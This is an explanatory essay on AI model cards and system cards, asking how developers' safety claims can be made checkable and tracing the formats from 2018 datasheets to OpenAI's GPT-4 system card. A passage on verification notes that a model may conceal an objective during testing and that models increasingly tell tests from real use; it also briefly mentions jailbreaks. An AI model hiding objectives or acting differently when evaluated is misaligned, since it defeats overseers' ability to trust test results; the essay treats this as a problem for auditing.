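# Model cards and system cards: whether AI developers' safety documentation can be checked

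## What a card is and when its claims can be checked

A model card is a structured document that an artificial intelligence developer publishes with a trained model, describing the model's intended use, test results and limits. The format comes from proposals made in 2018–2019. A system card is longer and also covers the model's safeguards, the tests for serious risks and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, now publish such documents with their releases. Terms vary (some people write "model report" or "safety card"), so "card" here means any of these documents where the difference does not matter.

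A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which the developer has tuned by running the program on large amounts of data. Most models with system cards take in and produce text. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to prevent harm, such as further training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. Despite their name, most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out much of the system around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) mentions login controls, record-keeping and limits on how many requests a user may send as examples of these other parts.

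A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. "Evaluation" is a vaguer word. In the 52 studies reviewed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), researchers use it for anything from a narrow procedure for measuring performance to an assessment of risks to society as a whole. A reader who sees "we evaluated the model for biological risk" therefore knows little about what the developer did. The developer may have given the model a quiz, hired experts to attack it for a month, or discussed the risk in a meeting.

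### The four parts of a safety claim

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats a claim as any declarative sentence that asserts a behaviour, capability, limitation or other property of a model. If the developer has evidence for this statement, there is also a test, a result, and an inference, which is the reasons for thinking that this result on this test makes the statement true.

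*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample text for an imaginary model that shows these parts. The statement is that the model lacks an expert's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions. Suppose the result is 47%. The inference is that the model cannot have expert skill at helping at a real bench, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier and the model does worse at it than science undergraduates, who score 60%.

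Even if the score is exactly right, the inference drawn from it could be wrong. The imaginary evaluators admit that about 30% of their questions dealt with techniques that most misuse would not need. Social scientists treat this as a problem of measurement validity, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* lists three closely related questions: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

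The inference matters most when the statement is a judgement about safety. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. They argue that developers release the least supporting material for the claims with the largest consequences. This is a position paper, and its grading of reproducibility from "high" to "near zero" is more judgement than count. The pattern is plausible, though, because a developer can publish a general-knowledge quiz at little risk but has good reason to keep a test about pathogens private.

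### Complete, reproducible, falsifiable

People who call a card "transparent" may be referring to its completeness, reproducibility or falsifiability. Completeness is the share of expected items that the developer has filled in. Reproducibility means that someone else could run the same test again and compare results. Falsifiability means that a reader can tell which result would overturn the conclusion.

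A card can have any of these without the others. A developer might fill in every heading with statements such as "experts tested the model extensively" and "the model may make mistakes", which completes the document but gives readers nothing to rerun or refute. Or the developer might release all the questions and code for a benchmark, so that anyone can reproduce the score, but base the conclusion on an "overall judgement" that no score would have changed. Some developers make a precise claim and give the exact score that would refute it, but test the model on questions that nobody outside the company has seen.

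A test can be reported very thoroughly and still be a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues state that a developer can meet their whole standard with badly flawed evaluations, as long as the document contains enough information for a reader to notice the flaws. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Small differences in wording can affect whether a claim can be checked. Moshood and colleagues discuss one documented claim that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts even without extensive jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards). A tester who finds the model complying has not contradicted this claim, since some compliance is expected if it is true. And because "occasionally" is not quantified, it is hard to say how much compliance would contradict it.

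Tests also cannot prove that a model always refuses a class of requests. One clear case of compliance disproves the claim, but a thousand refusals do not show that the model will refuse the next request. Moshood and colleagues therefore label a claim that survives their tests "no counterexample observed" rather than verified. The problem is worst for claims that a model lacks some hidden property. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test record as one that never had it. This is a practical concern because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Seth and Sankarapu still think behavioural tests are often adequate for checking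 narrow capability limits or demographic bias.

A claim can be true even if readers cannot check it. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it, but they add that a fragile claim may well be true. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 card for its model Claude Opus 4 includes a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, observe that a reader cannot tell whether those questions require recalling facts or planning, but they give no reason to doubt the score.

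### What a checkable claim needs

An outsider can check a claim only if it states which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on. Developers save many versions during training, and an early one may be weaker than the one customers get. Testing with safeguards on measures the product as most people use it, while testing with them off estimates what an attacker could do after getting past them. Testing only one way can mislead, and safeguards do not always lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests.

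The developer must also specify the protocol, including the elicitation: the prompts, tools, number of attempts and extra training that testers used to bring out the model's full ability. Reed and colleagues describe a case that shows why this matters. OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about faulty virology experiments, asking it to pick the single correct answer from a list. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so a reader would conclude that it was no better. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but the most likely explanation is that the easier format could no longer measure improvement at this level.

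The result needs a measure of uncertainty, usually a confidence interval, and the number of runs behind it. Without these, nobody can tell whether a second tester's different score contradicts the first or differs only by chance.

The threshold is the result at which the developer would have to change its conclusion. It is most useful if the developer fixes it before the test and deposits it with an outside body, because a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that its score was acceptable. Reed and colleagues concede that the science is young and that developers may have sound reasons for weighing all the evidence together instead of binding themselves to one number. They answer that a developer can still publish an indicative set of results that would have signalled higher risk, and revise it openly later. This seems like the right standard, because readers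 can still see what a bad result would have looked like.

The last condition is that someone other than the author has access to the material. Full publication is sometimes a bad idea, since a detailed biological test can itself be a guide to misuse. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers for research papers. Authors release the material publicly by default. If that would be dangerous, they show it to confidential reviewers. If even that is impossible, they may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's audit of public claims, suggests that these conditions are not always met in practice. The most common obstacles it reports are ambiguous wording, incomplete protocols and missing access.

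### Rewriting one sentence

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. A developer with better results will want to state that its model gives no such help. Suppose the card for an invented model, Heron, contains the sentence "The model does not meaningfully help novices."

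No result could refute the claim as written. If a tester showed that Heron had helped someone, the developer could reply that the person was no novice, or that the help was not meaningful. To make the claim testable, the developer first needs to define the people (those with no more than an undergraduate science degree) and the task (writing a workable plan for a set laboratory procedure, harmless in itself, within eight hours). The test also needs a comparison group with internet search and no model, because some novices would complete the task without Heron, and only the difference between the groups can be attributed to it.

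Naming the version, "Heron 2.1 as released, with its refusal training removed", lets a second tester work on the same object, and stops the developer from passing off a refusal as an inability. The protocol adds random assignment to the two groups, an hour's training in using the model, and graders who do not know which group wrote which plan. A critic can now say what was wrong with the elicitation, for instance that an hour was too short. Finally the developer replaces "meaningfully" with a number:

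> Access to Heron 2.1, with refusal training removed, raises the share of novices who complete the task by less than 15 percentage points over internet search alone.

Before the trial, the developer files a rule with an outside institute that the claim goes into the card only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below 15 points. For two groups of *n* people each, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, that interval is roughly (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*].

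Say there are 100 people in each group, and 26 succeed with Heron against 20 without. The difference is 6 points, with an interval from about −6 to 18. Under the filed rule the developer cannot make the claim, because the trial was too small to rule out 15 points of help. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 0 to 12, and the claim stands. If 50 of the original 100 had succeeded with Heron, the interval would be about 17 to 43. That is entirely above 15 points, so the result would refute the claim.

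The new sentence is much narrower than the old one. It covers one task, and a biologist might still reject the inference from that task to weapons work. The choice of fifteen points is also a judgement, but someone who thinks ten points of help would already be alarming can now dispute a specific number.

### Who does the checking

Whether the Heron claim can be checked depends on who is checking. Members of the public can read the card and send prompts to the released product. Moshood and colleagues found 56 safety claims in two system cards from 2026, and outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting. Most of the others concerned internal matters or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat. The public cannot repeat the Heron trial because it has no access to a version without refusal training.

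An evaluator working under a contract with the developer can get that version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the problem such arrangements address, which is that developers have inside information but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without the conflict often lack access. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. The UK institute belongs in this category even though it is part of the state, because it gets its access through voluntary agreements. The weakness of these arrangements is that the developer has a say in who does the evaluation and what they can examine. An ordinary reader who relies on an evaluator's confirmation also has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the evaluator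 is competent and free to report bad news.

A regulator has legal powers, so it depends less on the developer's goodwill. It could demand the threshold that Heron's developer filed and the graders' records, but it is less certain that it could use them well. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), writing about training data disclosures, judges that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate misleading ones. Seth and Sankarapu add that a developer may satisfy a statute with documents and its own attestation even when the underlying claim is hard to verify independently. A regulator that confirms only that Heron's developer filed a report has checked completeness. To check the claim, it would need the model, the protocol and people able to run the trial.

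## 2018–2019: datasheets and model cards

Today's card formats go back to a handful of papers from 2018 and 2019. Those papers dealt mainly with models that worked badly for particular groups of people, whereas much of a current system card covers weapons and cyberattacks. Developers were selling models and researchers were sharing datasets with little record of what they had been made for or whom they failed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) points out that systematic errors came to light only after the models were in use, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then measured how badly such systems performed on darker-skinned women.

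*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) describes three commercial programs that guessed gender from a photograph. They were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. A company buying one of these programs had no document that reported this difference. Gebru and colleagues attributed much of the problem to data, since a model is unlikely to work well on people who differ from those it learned from. They also worried about new tools that let non-experts build something with a dataset.

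### Seven groups of questions about a dataset

A datasheet describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and what people should use it for. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru and colleagues wrote questions for a dataset's creator to answer, in seven groups that roughly follow the dataset's life cycle. As an example, they filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs released in 2007 to test how well programs can tell whether two pictures show the same person.

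The *motivation* group covers who made the dataset, what task it was for, and who paid for it. A team mostly from the University of Massachusetts Amherst made the face dataset, with money from the US National Science Foundation.

*Composition* covers what the dataset contains, including known errors and the share of each subpopulation. The dataset has 13,233 photographs, and about 77.5% of the subjects are male, 83.5% are White, and 1.57% are 20 or younger. The creators did not have these percentages when they released the dataset. Other researchers calculated them later by paying three crowd workers to label each image. The datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The higher number must be right, because the datasheet also lists 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749.

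*Collection process* covers how the creators obtained the data, whom they paid, and whether the people in it knew and agreed. For this dataset, the team used software to gather pictures from online news articles. The subjects did not consent, and the answers on whether they were notified and whether there was an ethical review are both "Unknown".

*Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling* covers what happened to the raw data. The team ran a face detector over the photographs, threw out regions that were not faces, and took names from the captions. Faces that the detector missed never entered the dataset, so testing a recognition program on it would reveal little about Buolamwini's problem, which was that the software did not find her face at all.

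The other groups are *uses* (including tasks the dataset should not be used for), *distribution* (who may have it and under what licence) and *maintenance* (who hosts it, corrects it and keeps old versions).

Anyone with a copy of the dataset can recount the photographs and relabel a sample to check the percentages. These checks can't show whether the subjects agreed to be included, so a reader has to trust the creator or investigate. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets to verify or prove what a dataset contains. Their first aim is to make creators think, so they oppose filling in the answers automatically and worded the questions to discourage a plain yes or no.

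The researchers revised the datasheet questions over about a year, partly by trying them out on product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After outside lawyers commented, the researchers also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. I think this helped outsiders, even if the lawyers had other reasons for wanting it, because facts are easier to check than a legal opinion such as "we complied with the law." For example, one person in the photographs could contradict the statement "We notified everyone in the photographs."

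### Nine sections about a model

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a one- to two-page companion to the datasheet. Their example is a card for a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling.

| Section | What the developer should state | What the smiling classifier's card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network for images |
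| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, helping blind people; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the developer tested | Possibly relevant: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity. Tested: gender and age |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-offs, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
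| Evaluation data | Test data, reasons for choosing it, preparation | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise basic distributions | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Faces of public figures only |
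| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, untested groups | No results by race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or female |

The *factors* section can reveal gaps in testing. The developer has to list the factors that might matter and the ones it tested, and explain any difference. In the example, race and skin type are listed as factors that might matter but were not tested, because no public set of smiling photographs had the necessary labels. A reader can see this gap without knowing anything about face recognition, but a developer could hide it by leaving skin type off both lists.

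Mitchell and colleagues do not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accept that a full account of the training data may be impossible. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) later examined how much developers leave out in practice, using about 32,000 model cards.

More importantly, the format doesn't require developers to justify releasing a model. Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. The format has a place for ethical considerations, but no section where the developer must describe that review and defend its conclusion. A reader of an early model card could therefore check a good deal about how the model performed but very little about why releasing it was acceptable. Developers began documenting the release decision only later, in system cards.

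### How an average hides a group

The main technical requirement of a model card is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results for each group, and for combinations of groups such as older women, rather than only in total.

The smiling classifier's card uses four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling people whom the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling people whom it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

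All four error rates on the card lie between 4% and 14%. But the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for the other groups, and men as a whole have a higher false negative rate. The example below shows how a single average would affect such a gap. It uses invented numbers of photographs and assumes an error rate of 14% for older men and 4% for everyone else, the two ends of the card's range.

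| Group | Photographs labelled "smiling" | Labels that are wrong | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A developer who published only the bottom row would be reporting a true figure of 5%, and an older man would have no way of knowing that the model was wrong about people like him almost three times as often. The overall rate is an average in which each group counts according to its size:

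overall rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

where *w* is a group's share of the photographs in question and *e* is its error rate. A small group hardly moves the total. In a test set with the make-up of Labeled Faces in the Wild, Black women would be about 2% of the people, assuming that race and gender are independent (0.225 × 0.0847). A program that failed on a third of them and on nobody else would have an overall error rate of about 0.6%, which most buyers would consider excellent.

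Splitting results by one characteristic at a time may hide differences between groups. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and the error rate is 14% for older men and younger women and 4% for the other two groups. Men, women, older people and younger people would then all average 9%, so results split by age or gender alone would show no gap. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but they missed that the secretaries were White and the factory workers were men.

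Dividing the data this finely leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the results less certain. With 1,000 photographs, a rate of 14% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%. With 50 photographs, the interval would be about 4% to 24%, and the gap between groups might be mostly luck. So Mitchell and colleagues want intervals reported alongside the group results. On their own card, they calculated them by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many random samples from the test data and seeing how much the result varies.

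The choice of error rate matters as well. A high false discovery rate for older men could mean that the model makes more mistakes on their faces, but it could also mean that older men smile less in the photographs. If *s* is the share of a group that is smiling, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*s*]

If a model that detects smiles has a false positive rate (*f*) of 5% and a false negative rate (*m*) of 10% for two groups, its false discovery rate, the share of people labelled as smiling who are not, can still differ between them. It is about 5% in a group where half of the people are smiling and about 14% in a group where a quarter are. The model is fair by one common definition, equality of odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Someone who was wrongly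 labelled might disagree. Reporting all four error rates lets readers see what the disagreement is about.

Readers can also dispute the advice drawn from the numbers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be most useful where finding smiles matters more than finding their absence, such as in an application that picks out "fun moments". But their results imply that such an application would miss more of men's smiles than women's, and that its picks would be wrong more often for older men. I don't think the advice is sound for those users, and it is a strength of the card that it contains enough information for readers to make this objection.

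### The toxicity classifier

The second example card is for Perspective API, a model that many websites could use. This service from Jigsaw, a Google unit, scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw intended it to help human moderators and opposed using it for fully automated moderation.

A model may learn to treat the name of a group as an insult because so many of its training comments attack that group. To test for this, the evaluators put different identity terms into the same sentence templates. To give an invented example, "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is tall" should get similar scores. Real comments would be a poor test because the amount of genuine abuse differs so much between groups.

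The measure on this card is pinned AUC. Plain AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When calculated within one group, AUC can miss bias against that group. If the model raises the toxicity score of every comment containing "gay" by the same amount, the toxic ones still rank above the harmless ones and the AUC stays high. Pinned AUC mixes each group's comments with comments about other groups, so harmless comments about gay people must also rank below toxic comments about everyone else.

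Version 1 of the model did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already found. The developers worked on the problem, and by version 5 performance was more even. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with every release, and that routine cards might have helped the team find the bias earlier. That seems likely, though it's a judgement made with hindsight, and someone would still have had to think of testing those words.

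### Why outsiders can check these results

If the developer of the smiling classifier published the table of false discovery rates above, together with the model and the photographs, a sceptic could run the model on the same photographs, apply the same cut-off and count the mistakes. If she found 250 wrong labels among the older men instead of 140, the table would be false, however "accurate" or "fair" were defined. She could also test the model on new photographs of older men. She would then have to allow for chance in both samples, but a false discovery rate of 30% on a large, comparable set would still be strong evidence that the published figure did not generalise.

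To allow this sort of checking, Mitchell and colleagues wanted evaluation data to include datasets that third parties can use, with difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace where everybody is similar, they suggested one test set that resembles the workplace and another that includes children, elderly people and others for whom the model might work less well.

An outsider with access to Perspective API could check its model card without the proprietary training data. The template sentences were open source, so the outsider could submit them to the service and compare the scores with those in the card. This requires access to the same version of the model. If Jigsaw has withdrawn version 1, only Jigsaw can confirm the results the card reports for it.

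Rerunning the test also does not show whether it was a good test. According to the toxicity card itself, the artificial sentences cover a small set of very specific comments. Reproducing its scores exactly would not show how the model handles sarcasm, for example, or insults that name no group.

### Other formats proposed in 2018

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which document language datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) contrasts them with datasheets, which are general-purpose and have more than fifty questions. A data statement calls for details specific to language, such as the variety used in the texts and the demographics of the speakers. Gebru and colleagues add that it can be useful to record the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who labelled the texts. This would matter for a toxicity dataset, since a phrase that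 is friendly teasing in one community may look like abuse to a labeller from another. An outsider who knows the language can partly check the stated variety by reading the texts. The backgrounds of the speakers and labellers are much harder to check, particularly if the dataset's creator has removed their names for privacy.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard display of a dataset's "ingredients", similar to the panel on a packet of food, for developers to look at before training a model. The label is built from separate modules. Some are descriptive, but much of the label consists of statistics that software computes from the data, including joint distributions (for example, how many people are both Black and female). Anyone with the data can recompute these statistics, which makes the label the easiest of the dataset formats to check.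 It is weaker on matters that the data doesn't show, such as consent. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design one label for very different datasets, and that comparing a dataset with supposed "ground truth" data is risky, presumably because the comparison data may also be flawed.

IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed documentation for AI services, which are what customers buy. The proposal was based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a standardised document in which companies in many industries describe a product's origin and the safety and performance tests it went through, often without any legal duty to do so. An AI supplier would fill in a FactSheet on the service's purpose, performance, safety (including fairness and explainability), security and provenance for customers to examine. The two worked examples describe fictitious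 services, so they don't show whether a real supplier would fill in the form candidly. The comparison with other industries is also imperfect, because a supplier needs a standard to declare conformity to, and Mitchell and colleagues observed at about the same time that machine learning had no standard stress tests. Without such tests, customers mostly learn from a declaration which tests the supplier chose.

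These formats overlap, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested attaching any of the others to a model card. But some take much more work than others. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets and nutrition labels for three popular datasets, but introduces a shorter "data brief" because resources were too limited to do the same for many more. Datasheets and model cards have nonetheless lasted. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers introducing them have each been cited over 2,000 times, and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset they add to their registries.

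### What the authors conceded about honesty

Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent developers from misleading readers, whether intentionally or not.

A developer who wants to look good can do so without inventing numbers, by choosing groups between which the gap is small, the one error rate that is equal across groups, or test data that resembles the training data. It might also make any of these choices innocently, and the unintended cases are probably more common. The developer is supposed to justify these choices in the model card, which helps, but the justification comes from the same person who made them.

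Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe the card as one tool among many, alongside third-party audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and better ways for users to report problems. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may expose its creator to legal risk or give away proprietary information. They believe the benefits to the field significantly outweigh the drawbacks, but the company that takes the legal risk doesn't get most of the benefit.

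### Verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether any of them followed their own. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that developers needed ways to prove their claims. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and engineering practices rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and has several dozen authors, many of them at AI companies. It did not go through formal peer review, and most of the authors did not have to endorse all of it.

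The central term in Brundage and colleagues' paper is the verifiable claim, defined as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. The paper gives examples of what developers tend to promise, from following their own stated rules on data use to acting in line with society's interests. An auditor with the right records could catch a company breaking its data rules, but it's hard to think of a record that would settle whether the company acted in society's interests.

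The report makes ten recommendations, several of which would fill the gap that model cards left. The most direct is third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor would see confidential material and report whether the developer's public claims were true, so developers could no longer use legitimate secrecy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues say such audits could build on model cards and datasheets. But nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system, and the report recommends only that a coalition set up a task force to study how to carry out audits and who would pay for them.

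They also propose bounties, like those software companies pay for reports of security flaws. A developer could publish a card and offer money to anyone who finds harmful behaviour that it does not mention. I like this idea because it gives outsiders a reason to read the card closely and developers a reason to make it thorough. They acknowledge that some problems are hard to find even with a reward, and that there may be too few people looking.

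Academics often lack the computing power to test claims about large models, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to fund more of it. They also want at least one developer to report in detail how much computing power a single project uses. An auditor with such figures might notice that a company has far more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, and ask what the rest was for. The remaining recommendations concern attacks by a developer's own testers, sharing incident reports, keeping logs of how a system was built and run, research into models' inner workings, protecting privacy during training, and secure chips.

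The report takes its structure for a safety argument from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, where engineers use a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. Engineers have to write down the argument, which corresponds to the inference in a card's safety claim, so that a regulator can challenge it. Early model cards contain plenty of evidence and some narrow claims, but they have no section for arguing that the model is safe to release.

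Brundage and colleagues also noticed that developers and researchers had so far paid more attention to documenting bias than safety. This may be partly because, as they point out, narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, though the public usually cares about the general ones. Anyone with the model and the photographs can check an error rate for older men, but there is no test set for safety in general. Even checkable claims need someone to check them, and Brundage and colleagues do not think that burden should fall on consumers and citizens. When someone shows a claim to be false, the people it harms may still be too weak to make the developer change anything. Brundage and colleagues conclude that regulation will have to make developers produce evidence for their important claims.

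## 2019–2025: from model cards to system cards

Companies began publishing model cards soon after the 2019 paper, at first roughly in the nine-section form. By 2023, the developers of the largest models were publishing a different kind of document, with less information about how they had built the model and more about whether it was dangerous. Cards became much more relevant to the decision to release a model, but outsiders could check less of what was in them.

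### Toolkits, templates and OpenAI's first cards

Writing a careful model card takes a lot of work, and Google tried to automate some of it. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) describes software that copies figures from a training pipeline's records into the card, such as the number of examples in each class and the model's scores. The developer then chooses which measures and graphs to display, and writes the passages on intended use, limitations and ethics by hand.

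Gebru and colleagues had opposed automatic answers in datasheets because they wanted creators to stop and think. The toolkit mostly avoids this objection because it supplies only numbers, and it should also prevent copying errors. But a developer could still leave the graph of errors for older men out of a card whose figures are all exact.

Hugging Face instead provided a template that anyone uploading a model can fill in. It has headings for uses, out-of-scope uses, biases, training data and evaluation, and it prints "More Information Needed" where the uploader writes nothing. This design is good because it shows readers what is missing. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, the platform held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and over half of the repositories had incomplete documentation.

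OpenAI's first model cards were short. It published one in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, to give people a sense of the issues inherent to such models. In the card, OpenAI said it did not support uses that require the generated text to be true, and it advised against putting the model into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the relevant biases. It also reported no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions on tests for gender, racial and religious bias. Outsiders could check this result because OpenAI had released both versions for download.

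In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let customers send it prompts, so outsiders could no longer examine the model directly. The public repository still contained a model card, statistics on the languages in the training data, and samples of text that appeared in both the training data and the benchmarks, according to its listing on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The accompanying paper described the architecture, training dataset and training process.

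### Meta's system cards and DALL·E 2

Meta published a prototype "system card" in February 2022 for the software that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. Alsallakh and colleagues (2022) proposed the format in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to show a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains the need to go beyond model cards with the example of an image classifier that might help one system flag harmful pictures and another recommend pictures a user would like. A card about the classifier alone would not show what happens to its output.

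Meta wrote these cards for ordinary users, and eventually published 22 of them for Facebook and Instagram. They explain which signals affect a ranking and which controls a user has. This information is useful but difficult to test, because a user who changes a setting and sees different posts cannot tell whether the setting was the cause. Meta also warned that a card may be out of date because its systems change constantly, and that too much detail could help attackers.

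In April 2022, OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group, with a document called "Risks and Limitations" that summarised initial findings on potential risks and the measures OpenAI had taken against them. The file was named "system-card", as a link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows. This kind of card was starting to explain a release as well as a model. An article collected by the AI Incident Database quotes the document's warning that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology, a risk outside the model itself. The document accompanied a staged release, which began with trusted users and expanded to a beta version in July 2022, after OpenAI had gained confidence in its safety systems.

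### The GPT-4 card beside a 2019 card

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 with two documents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers capabilities, and the *GPT-4 System Card* covers risks and safeguards. The table compares both with Mitchell and colleagues' card for the smiling classifier.

| Item | Smiling classifier, 2019 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A neural network for images | A "Transformer-style" model; size, hardware and computing power withheld |
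| Training data | The training portion of a named public dataset | Public and licensed data; how OpenAI built the dataset withheld |
| Test data | The test portion of the same dataset | Public benchmarks and exams, plus private sets of prompts for many safety tests |
| Results by group | Error rates by gender and age, with confidence intervals | Scores by language on a general-knowledge test; selected examples of social bias |
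| Uses | Intended and out-of-scope uses | Broad possible uses; some prohibited ones, such as law enforcement decisions |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) | None | More than 50 outside experts |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication |
| Safeguards | None | Refusal training, data filtering, monitoring of users |
| Release decision | None | A short statement of the considerations OpenAI balanced |

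OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the technical details, but did not say which reason applied to which details. A training method might help a reckless competitor, but a breakdown of the training data by language, which OpenAI had published for GPT-3, seems less likely to. OpenAI said it would share further details with third parties who could advise on the trade-off between these concerns and transparency.

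The omissions also limited what readers could do with the results OpenAI did publish. One of the more impressive claims in the technical report is that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, soon after training started. It fitted a curve to much smaller models,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI drew the graph with GPT-4's computing power set to 1, so a reader can see that the last point lies on the curve without being able to work out how much computing power any of the points stands for. OpenAI also recorded predictions of GPT-4's scores on programming problems before training finished, and admitted that the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The safety tests had no equivalent, in which OpenAI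 recorded beforehand what a worrying result would be.

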